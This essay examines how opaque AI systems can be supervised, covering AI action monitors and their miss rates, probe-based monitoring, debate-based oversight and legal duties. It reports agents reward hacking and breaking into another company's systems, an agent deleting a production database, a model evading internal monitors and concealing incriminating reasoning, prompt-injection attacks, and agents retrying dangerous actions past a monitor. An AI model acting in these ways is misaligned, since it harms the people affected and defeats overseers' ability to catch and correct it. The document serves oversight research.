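The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about its work, because a plausible justification, such as a claim that the user already approved a deletion, could lead the monitor to allow a bad action.

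Anthropic also hides from the monitor what the agent's actions return, such as the text of files and web pages. This protects the monitor from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI will read. Suppose a file contains instructions to send the project's passwords to a website, and the agent tries to. The monitor never sees the file, but it can see that the agent is about to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned.

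The monitor became worse at catching overreach when Anthropic gave it the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions. A version given only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for because it didn't have their messages.

This design supervises each decision without access to the agent's reasons, which counts directly against the second premise of the argument from opacity. The monitor can often recognise a bad action by comparing it with the user's request. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined also count against the premise. In these cases the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, and the agent's reasons would not settle what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change to shared code has not necessarily agreed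 to let it overwrite the code's history.

Sometimes, though, knowing the agent's grounds for an action would help the monitor. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the list of jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A monitor that sees only the request and the attempted deletion cannot tell whether the agent found the job's number in the list or made it up.

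OpenAI takes a different view, and its own tests favoured monitors that could read a model's reasoning. The two companies' findings are compatible because they concern different failures. An agent that plans to cheat may write down the plan while its actions look ordinary. An overeager agent is trying to help, so it may write a sincere and persuasive case for going too far. Anthropic accepts that the two methods complement each other.

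### How often the monitor is wrong

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached. The complete monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones. The fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% and missed 6.6%. The slower check removed most of the false alarms, but it also let through some overreaching actions that the filter had stopped.

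Suppose agents at a company take 100,000 actions that reach the monitor, and 100 of them are dangerous. At those rates, the results would be roughly as follows:

| | Fast filter alone | Complete monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 8,490 | 400 |

The complete monitor would block 483 actions, of which 83, or about one in six, would be dangerous. Its false alarm rate is low, but harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones 999 to 1. If only 10 of the 100,000 actions were dangerous, about 2% of the blocks would be justified. A person reviewing every block would soon learn to expect a harmless command. Claude Code mostly avoids this problem by letting the agent try another way, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry.

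Reviewing the blocked actions would not catch the 17 dangerous actions the monitor allowed. They are among the 99,517 actions that passed, and finding them would require the kind of review the monitor was meant to replace.

The example combines rates from different tests, so it is only a rough guide. The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Overreach that nobody noticed is missing from the sample and may be harder to detect. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

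The miss rate also depends on what the monitor has to recognise. In the same March tests, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. A later version missed 11% of the staged commands that paid testers nearly always approved. Those commands were clearly dangerous, but whether a real action is overreach often depends on how much a vague request permits.

Each retry gives an agent another chance to get past the monitor. If an agent pursued the same dangerous result through three different commands, and the monitor had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The attempts would probably not be independent, because a monitor that recognises a danger once is likely to recognise it again. But retries still add risk, so the agent should not have unlimited attempts before a person takes over.

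Anthropic concludes that auto mode is a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviews every action. Few people seem to keep up such careful review for long.

### What OpenAI checks before and after an action

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system, disclosed by OpenAI in March, that reviewed its employees' coding-agent sessions after they ended. A model read the agent's actions and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people. This could reveal a problem and help the company prevent the next one, but it was real-time supervision only if someone could still undo what the agent had done.

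OpenAI changed its approach after hundreds of agents it was developing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) explains that the agents were looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation without being caught.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new arrangement in which activation probes run on every token, or piece of text, that the model produces. If the probes detect something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring detects concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research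 teams. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The probes can react before an agent acts, but a human could take an hour to respond. That may be soon enough to stop an agent that spends a night exploring a network. It would be far too late for an agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database with a single call, unless someone could reverse the deletion.

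The rule about pausing suits an opaque system because staff can stop the agent without first working out why it acted as it did. If they remain unsure, the activity stops. Knight Capital's technicians had no such rule and searched for the fault while the system kept trading.

OpenAI relies on other measures to prevent actions in advance. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and sandboxing, which isolates a program and limits what it can reach, separately from monitoring. In August the company tightened the isolation of research systems that run code written by models and cut more of them off from the internet. These limits apply regardless of why a model acts, much as a price collar blocks an order even if no one knows why an algorithm placed it.

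OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. In August, it required monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs that involved tools and used models at least as capable as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. (Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results.) When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it extended similar monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). By late October, it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described four automated layers followed by a human response. Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that outside evaluators found gaps in the system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its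 working safeguards, according to Constantin's *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (2026).

Such coverage is expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A small company could hardly build such a system itself, but it could buy agents from a provider that runs one.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on what the model writes. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning trace. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without the internal monitors detecting it. The same announcement reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra behaves better,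 but it could also have received fewer flags because it reveals less.

Probes may help because they measure a model's internal activity and do not rely on its text. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, and built probes to detect the hacking as it happens. A probe's warning comes without an explanation, but a monitor that only has to pause the agent may not need one.

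### What if the monitor is opaque too?

According to the regress objection, a monitor only moves the empty duty from the command to the monitor's verdict. If nobody can say why the monitor allowed a command, its verdict seems to need supervision as much as the command did. A second monitor could check the first, but it would be opaque too, and so would a third. The chain ends either with a machine that nobody checks or with a person who cannot tell a good verdict from a bad one.

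Investigators faced a version of this problem after the Hugging Face incident. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. A person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. METR therefore used AI to analyse the transcripts, at a cost of about $400,000. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe the remaining doubt about how the investigators could know that their AI was telling the truth about the agents.

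The best reply is that people can test a monitor without understanding it. A tester mixes actions known to be dangerous with harmless ones and counts the monitor's mistakes. The monitor may have only seconds for each action, but the people who decide which test actions are dangerous can take days. The monitor then supervises the agent's individual decisions while people supervise the monitor's overall performance. They do not need to examine each verdict if they keep measuring how often the verdicts are wrong.

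In one test of this kind, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had fooled the monitor. Anthropic improved the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a collection of code was public. Apollo then tested it with attacks that it had never shared with Anthropic. The monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unshared attacks matter because a developer can easily tune a monitor to pass tests that the developer has already seen.

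Anthropic also commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This result shows little about the monitor, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks turned off. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time under Auto-review, an automated permission check in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI has since released a new version of that check.

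A monitor is useful even when developers have tested the agent, because those tests leave some risk that the monitor can reduce. In the example above, the agents would have carried out 100 dangerous actions without a monitor and 17 with one. A monitor's mistakes are also easier to count than an agent's, because a monitor only has to allow or block an action.

However, the two systems may share blind spots. Anthropic's monitor is a Claude model that checks other Claude models, and both may mistake a live database for a test copy. Its 17% miss rate should reflect some of these shared errors, because the test used real mistakes by Claude, but not the ones that people also overlooked. Tests are even weaker evidence about an agent that deliberately avoids detection, since it may choose a method that no tester thought of.

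Testing a second model requires cases with known answers, which a bank often lacks. The model could compare the income on every loan application with the applicant's payslips, and the bank could test it by planting errors such as a missing digit. The model could check every refusal this way, which no single officer has time to do. But if the file is accurate, the model can offer little more than another score. The bank rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it usually can't tell how reliable that score is for the refusals that are hardest to judge.

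### Does the law let a machine do the supervising?

Some laws require automated supervision, such as the order limits in American and European trading rules. But the EU also requires people to watch the algorithms, so a firm there can't leave all the supervision to its software.

Negligence law is flexible too, because it requires reasonable precautions but rarely requires that a person carry them out. Suppose each of the 100 dangerous actions in the example would cause $1,000 of damage on average. A monitor that stopped 83 of them would prevent $83,000 of losses. If the monitor cost $5,000 to run, including retries after false alarms, a company would struggle to defend not using it under the Hand formula. Htin's burden of precaution seemed to become infinite when a person had to verify an opaque output, but with a monitor it would be an ordinary expense. The company would still be responsible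 for choosing a suitable monitor and for acting on evidence that it was failing.

Article 22 of the GDPR is much harder to satisfy with a second model, because that model only adds more automated processing. If one model drafts a refusal and another approves it, the decision is still fully automated, however accurate the models are.

Suppose a monitor reads the bank's 2,400 monthly refusals and sends the 100 most doubtful to an officer, who reviews them properly before the letters go out. Those 100 decisions can fall outside the prohibition in Article 22, but the bank would need to rely on an exception for the other 2,300, because no person took part in them. Yet this arrangement might protect applicants better than having the officer skim every file, since a careful review of the most doubtful cases can catch more wrongful refusals. Skimming may not satisfy Article 22 either, although the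 officer's signatures would make it look more like compliance.

California's SB 947 likewise calls for a human reviewer. Software could presumably gather the personnel records and work samples, but a person would have to review them. Colorado's rules go further and bar AI assistance in the review that a rejected person can request. A second system probably wouldn't help an employer rebut Colorado's presumption either, because a manager who reads one model's assessment of another model's ranking has done little independent analysis.

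The EU's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems, so a bank could not name a second AI system as the overseer of its loan model. But Article 14 also lets providers build oversight measures into the system, and an AI monitor could be one of them. Most plausibly, the Act allows a monitor to watch the system and stop it, provided that people can understand the monitor's warnings, know its limitations and overrule it. Remote biometric identification is an exception because the Act requires a check by two people.

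That reading does not settle how much the people must do. Someone who takes over only after the monitor has blocked 20 actions can intervene, but learns nothing about the dangerous actions that the monitor allowed. A regulator could reasonably also expect that person to examine a sample of the allowed actions and to have recent test results for the monitor. Article 14 states neither requirement, and a provider could argue that neither is proportionate for a system whose mistakes are easy to reverse.

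## Can people check decisions they could not have made themselves?

A person who reviews a sample of the actions a monitor allowed may not know enough to judge them, especially if the AI system is better at the work than they are. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways for a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, to supervise a more capable system. They start from the premise that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. For example, anyone can check the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if they could not have found the factors themselves.

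### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge published a four-page note and source code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but no paper. The code is 17 million lines long. At one line a second, a person would need more than six months to read it without a break.

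The next day, the communities around Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria. The formal statement must match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, the code must compile, it must prove that statement and not a similar one, and the proof must be valid. Only the wording of the statement required mathematical judgement, and experts had already vetted it because it was part of Mathlib. Programs tested the rest. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several independent proof checkers accepted the proof. One checker took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

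Each step of a Lean proof has to follow from axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. A program can check this without knowing why anyone chose the step, so it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a person, a language model or a lucky guess. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI, but the proof already had a Lean certificate. This is the clearest counterexample to the second premise of the argument from opacity.

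Proof checkers can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in the number found in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. In theory, an AI system could exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen one try without being instructed to. Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers, and Breitner wrote one that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. The objection that every opaque checker needs another checker is therefore much weaker in mathematics, because the chain ends with a short statement that people can read and a checker that they have good reason to trust.

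Mathematicians can also wait for the check before they announce a result, because a delay of half an hour does a theorem no harm. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), a mathematician named Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

### Why a loan refusal has no such test

To check a loan refusal in the same way, the bank would need a formal definition of a correct refusal and a mechanical test of whether this one meets it. The bank could write a rule such as "refuse anyone with more than a 10% chance of default", but no program could verify that an applicant meets it, because her chance of default is an estimate that varies with the model and the people it compares her with. The bank also never learns whether an applicant it refused would have defaulted. There is no agreed definition of a fair refusal either.

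Medical choices are hard to check for two reasons. Nobody sees the result of the treatment that the patient did not have, and even with perfect forecasts for two treatments, the right choice may depend on whether the patient would accept worse side effects for an extra year of life. A proof checker such as Lean cannot check that preference, and the doctor can learn it only from the patient.

A program can check only some aspects of a coding agent's commands. For example, a company could write a formal rule that no command may delete a storage volume holding the only backup, and a program could test every deletion against it. This check would have blocked the deletion of PocketOS's database, provided the program had an accurate record of where the backups were. But nobody has a mechanical test for whether a command does what the user wanted.

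A person can sometimes check parts of a claim even when checking all of it would take too long. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person who questions a language model and accepts its claim only after enough checks succeed. One of their examples is an organiser reviewing a conference schedule that is claimed to have no conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet 50 requirements, such as never putting a speaker in two rooms at once, and breaks one. An organiser who checks 20 requirements at random has a 40% chance of finding the problem, however persuasively the model defends the schedule.

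More checks catch more false claims, but each one also gives the organiser another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. If the organiser gets each check right 98% of the time, a flawless schedule will pass all 20 checks only about 67% of the time. The theory also covers only statements that are definitely true or false, so it doesn't cover whether a loan refusal was fair.

If someone who had read the whole schedule pointed to the conflict, the organiser would need to make only one check. In debate, a second AI model does that job.

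### How a debate is meant to work

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a judge less capable than either decides which is right. The method assumes that every false claim rests on a flaw that the opponent can show the judge.

Suppose an AI system claims that 1,024 payments add up to €5 million, but the true total is lower. A second system disputes this, and the judge has time to look at only one receipt. The judge asks the first system to state a total for each half of the payments. The two totals have to add up to €5 million, so at least one must be wrong, and the second system, which has read every receipt, identifies a wrong one. The process then repeats with that half. After ten rounds only one payment is left (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the judge compares the claimed amount with the receipt.

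If the original total had been correct, the first system could have given true figures in every round, and the last payment would have matched its receipt whichever halves the opponent disputed. So the honest side can always win this game, and a judge who could never have added up all the payments can still reach the right verdict.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and proved a general version of this result. In theory, a judge with limited time can use a debate to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if solving them would take longer than the age of the universe. Most computer scientists believe that a judge who reads only one side's solution can check a much smaller class of problems.

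Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. In their version, one debater writes out the result of every step in a computation, and the other names one step it says is wrong. If there are s steps, the judge reads log₂ s bits to identify the disputed step and three more to check its result against its two inputs. For a million steps, the total is about 23 bits.

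These proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never gets the final check wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need so little human attention. The proofs also require a question whose answer follows from steps that the judge can check, and a debate about whether an applicant would repay her loan may never reach such a step.

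### Flaws that neither side can find

In the payments example, the opponent knows which half is wrong. A dishonest debater can try to prevent this by breaking a false claim into many smaller ones, only one of which is false, so that neither side can feasibly find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives an example in which a debater knows that an argument is false but cannot find the error. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. The opponent can run a fast test which shows that the number is not prime, so it knows that one of the 100 claims is false. But the test does not reveal the factors, and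 finding them could take far too long. If the opponent challenges a range at random, it has a 99% chance of picking a true claim and losing.

In the paper's solution, one model, the prover, still breaks the problem into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true instead of looking for the false one. To win, the prover has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, which it can't do if neither model can tell the false claim from the true ones. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true. Together, those small doubts are enough to undermine an argument that needs every claim to hold.

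The protocol also requires honest provers to find arguments that still hold when the estimates contain small errors. Some true claims may have no such argument.

### Critiques and answers that are easier to check

In a critique, which takes fewer resources than a debate, one model answers a question, another looks for flaws in the answer, and the judge reads both. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise. Critiques will therefore remain useful as systems become more capable only if critics improve at least as fast as answers become harder to criticise.

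Developers can also train a model to give answers that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions that a small verifier model could evaluate, and people with little time also found these solutions easier to check. A coding agent trained this way might move a database in ten small steps, with a test after each, instead of writing one long script. But this training aims at clear reasoning more than true conclusions, as Elasky and colleagues point out, so the supervisor still has to check the answers.

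### When does a debate help an AI judge?

Elasky and colleagues describe two 2024 studies that reached different conclusions about how much debates between AI models help judges. Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge could not see, and the debates helped weaker judges find the right answers. Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller and less consistent benefits. Some of the improvement in Khan's study probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. A loan officer who already has the whole file is more like the judges in Kenton's study.

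Elasky and colleagues then tested whether a critic helps a judge who can see everything. A stronger model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, the same model criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this form of debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. Debate produced better verdicts in three of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy and were about as likely to reject correct ones.

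In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also became less careful once they had a critic's opinion to read. In one pair, judges worked through the answer themselves in 67% to 82% of their correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. They began to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it, as a loan officer might defer to a score.

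A single critique improved verdicts as much as a full debate with rebuttals, and it is quicker and cheaper, which matters for real-time use. Other formats may suit some judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together, step by step. Compared with a debate, this raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but slightly lowered those of stronger judges.

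Oversight becomes harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured this gap with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. At a 400-point gap in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about spotting hidden liars), 10.0% in a game where the overseer had to detect a backdoor (a hidden way into a program), and 9.4% in a war game. The success rates fell further for stronger systems. The backdoor game is the closest of the four to supervising a coding agent, so the debate result may overstate how well such supervision would work.

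### How well do people judge debates?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. In the main debate experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Only 41.3% of participants chose the right answer before reading the debate, partly because about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Afterward, 57.6% chose correctly. Consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

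The debate clearly corrected some people's mistakes, but 57.6% accuracy is poor when guessing would give 50%. The percentages correspond to 92 people, too few to show that they did better than guessing. Groups did somewhat better after the debate. When the researchers combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges were usually much more accurate to begin with, but debate did not reliably improve their accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

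A debater can also win judges over without offering better evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to include jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early claim that colours how people read the rest, without changing the facts of the story. The changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only rewrites that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary debates may mislead people less.

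However, a model can learn such tricks by itself if its developer rewards it for winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems and used a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In early trials, the model playing the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words.

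With that limit, the critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Without any critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Training against the known correct answers, which developers lack for many real tasks, reached 77.3%. The study used the judge to train the model, not to supervise live decisions. This training could still help a supervisor by leaving fewer bad decisions to catch.

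### Could a debate come before every decision?

The debates in the Carro experiment had at most 600 words, which take about two and a half minutes to read. Liu and colleagues expected participants to need 15 minutes, including instructions and questionnaires, and paid each $4.50. A bank that allowed 15 minutes for each of its 2,400 monthly refusals would need 600 hours a month, or almost four full-time officers, which is expensive but possible. At the same rate, a company whose coding agents take 100,000 actions would need 25,000 hours, so people could check only a small fraction of the actions. It would need an AI judge for the rest, and a single critique would add two model calls before each action, one for the critic and one for the judge.

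Errors are a greater obstacle than cost for the bank. Suppose that 10 of the 2,400 refusals are wrongful and that the judge is right 90% of the time, far more often than the people in these experiments were. The judge would catch 9 of the 10 wrongful refusals but also object to 239 of the 2,390 justified ones. Fewer than one in 25 of the objections would be correct, and the bank would have to review all 248 cases again.

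The method works better on decisions that something else has already marked as doubtful. If the bank escalated 100 refusals that included 5 of the wrongful ones, the same judge would catch 4 or 5 and object wrongly to 9 or 10. About one objection in three would be correct, which is enough to justify a careful second review. But nobody would debate the other 5 wrongful refusals, because the bank had not escalated them.

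The judge's confidence could help decide which cases need another review. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts in which people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts met that threshold.

Debate also helps more when the two sides can argue about facts the officer can check. In the case of the applicant who missed payments while in hospital, a critic could point out that the dates match those in her discharge letter, and the officer could confirm this in a minute. If the file is accurate and contains nothing unusual, the debaters can only exchange opinions about whether she would repay, and the officer might side with whichever model writes better.

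Irreversible actions also suit debate, because a company that holds them for a day has plenty of time for a critique. A critic with access to PocketOS's storage settings could have objected that the backups were on the same volume, and a person could have checked that before allowing the deletion.

### What could a court learn from the transcript?

A court may be unable to tell whether an explanation of how a system reached its decision is accurate or complete. A debate transcript mostly contains claims about the decision itself, and the court can check some of them. The transcript also records which objections the supervisor saw before acting.

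Suppose the critic told the loan officer that the missed payments coincided with a hospital stay, and the officer signed the refusal without opening the discharge letter. The transcript would show that the bank had a specific warning and ignored it. Andrew Caspersen's employer had similar notice of his missing fee. An accurate explanation might have shown that the missed payments lowered the applicant's score by 84 points, but it would not have shown that the officer had reason to doubt their significance.

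A transcript without objections is weaker evidence for the bank, and it means little unless the bank can also show how often the critic misses errors in tests.

A debate can reach the correct verdict and still be unfair or harmful. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) write in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters who make only accurate claims can still choose which claims to present, how to frame them and how to order them. In their mathematical model, a debater can use this freedom to convey information about an unrelated question without reducing its chance of winning, and the amount of information can grow with every round. For example, a debater defending a justified refusal might keep mentioning the applicant's district, which could make the officer more suspicious of the next applicant from there. A court that checked only whether the first refusal was right would miss this,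 but it might find the pattern by comparing transcripts.

The debaters argue about whether the loan model was right to refuse the applicant, and neither needs to know how the model reached its decision. No transcript of their debate would therefore show the court why the model refused.

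## What could a supervision duty sensibly require of opaque systems?

A debate transcript can show a court which warnings a supervisor saw, but the court must also know what duty the law placed on the supervisor or their organisation. Researchers have proposed several ways to define that duty when nobody can follow a system's reasoning. The proposals differ mainly in who owes the duty and whether anyone can breach it before harm occurs.

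### Duties for the organisation

Green, who doubts that people can reliably oversee government algorithms, would put the burden on institutions instead. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. An agency that adopted the algorithm without this evidence would be in breach even if nobody had yet been harmed.

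If the same rule applied to banks, a bank could hide 50 wrongful refusals among the files its officers review and count how many they overturn. It could run this test without understanding its loan model, but it would have to know that the planted refusals were wrong. That is easy if the bank creates the error itself, for example by deleting a digit from an applicant's income. For harder cases, it could attach refusals to the old files of borrowers who repaid, but those are people the bank chose to lend to, and they may differ from the people it refuses. Somebody would also have to decide how many wrongful refusals the officers can acceptably miss.

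Htin divides the burden between deployers and developers. A deployer would have to design the supervisor's job around what people can do and train them for the system's failures. A deployer would be negligent if it merely put a person in the loop, or if it used a black box for high-stakes decisions without aids such as saliency maps. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognised risk management standard. Both would have to keep monitoring the system after release. A developer would breach this duty by leaving a known weakness unfixed, and a deployer by failing to report a major failure or near miss to a central database.

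A court could enforce all of these duties without knowing how the system reached a decision, but some might achieve little. Saliency maps have mostly failed to improve doctors' decisions in experiments, so a hospital could supply them and catch no more errors than before. A developer with complete paperwork could also escape liability for a model that makes serious mistakes. The reporting duty is more promising because, as Htin points out, a failure that appears often enough in the database becomes foreseeable, so the next developer who ignores it is careless.

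The framework by Gaube and colleagues spreads supervision over at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI-generated report, a developer might notice that the system's accuracy is declining across many reports, and a compliance officer might order the developer to retrain it. A template records who does each job, what information they receive and what they can do about a problem. When the researchers applied it to hiring, they found two designated overseers who might each have left the work to the other. A regulator could require the template, although it is not a legal proposal, and treat the lack of an overseer or a missed check as a breach. A completed template would not prove that the oversight worked. Gaube and colleagues would judge that by whether the oversight made harm less likely or less severe.

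### What the person is there to do

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several reasons for involving a person. The person may correct errors or bias, take over when the system fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or be accountable for it. The paper argues that policymakers should regulate the person and machine together instead of carelessly adding a person.

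What counts as a breach would then depend on the person's role. A bank that employs an officer to take over when the loan model fails would be in breach if the officer could not switch the model off. If the officer's job is to give reasons, the bank would be in breach if its letter gave only "low score" as the reason. Opacity barely affects the officer's power to switch off the model. It prevents the officer from giving the model's reasons, but an officer who decides the case again can give their own. A law that requires only "human oversight" does not specify the role, so a bank whose officer corrects nothing could argue that the officer was there for emergencies.

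Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta proposes a test of whether the person supervising a system had real control. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), the test has four conditions: access to relevant information, functional understanding, a real possibility of contradicting the system, and effective power to intervene. Someone who lacks these does not control the decisions they sign. Failing the test does not create liability by itself, because the claimant must also show that the poor oversight caused the harm.

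In some cases, a court could award damages for the lost chance of a better result. Suppose an officer signs a wrongful refusal without opening the file, and the refusal costs the applicant €10,000. If a proper review would have had an 80% chance of catching the mistake, the lost chance is worth €8,000. But if the file was accurate and nothing in it contradicted the score, a proper review might have had almost no chance of catching the mistake, and the damages would be close to zero. Opacity can therefore defeat a claim at this stage even when the duty was clear and the officer breached it.

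In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) define human involvement using computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can compute. They treat the person as an oracle, a source of answers that a program can consult during a calculation, and ask how far those answers can change the result.

In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the program finish or stop it. In an endpoint action, the program does its work, and then the person makes one real choice that determines the result. In an involved interaction, the person and the program exchange questions and answers, with no limit fixed in advance. For example, a credit model might prompt a credit officer for something to replace an applicant's missing credit history, then recalculate using the answer.

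Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least an endpoint action in high-stakes cases, and ideally an involved interaction. A bank would be in breach if its officer's answers could never change the result, and an auditor could look for this by entering different answers for the same file. Chiodo and colleagues see the same problem in the SCHUFA case, where the lender seemed to make a choice at the end but looked only at the score, which a program could have done just as well.

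However, officers can answer many questions without improving a decision. Chiodo and colleagues accept that it is easy to show that a person is involved but much harder to show that they contribute anything meaningful. Involved interaction also makes it harder to say who caused a mistake, because each answer changes the next question. "Trivial" monitoring can also be very useful. A person who could only stop PocketOS's deletion could have saved the database.

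### Grading the duty by what can be undone

A supervision duty also has to specify how much attention each decision needs. It could grade decisions by their stakes and by how easily someone can reverse them:

| Decision | Duty | Examples of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible, such as deleting the only backup | A competent person approves it first | Nobody approves it, or the approver lacks the facts |
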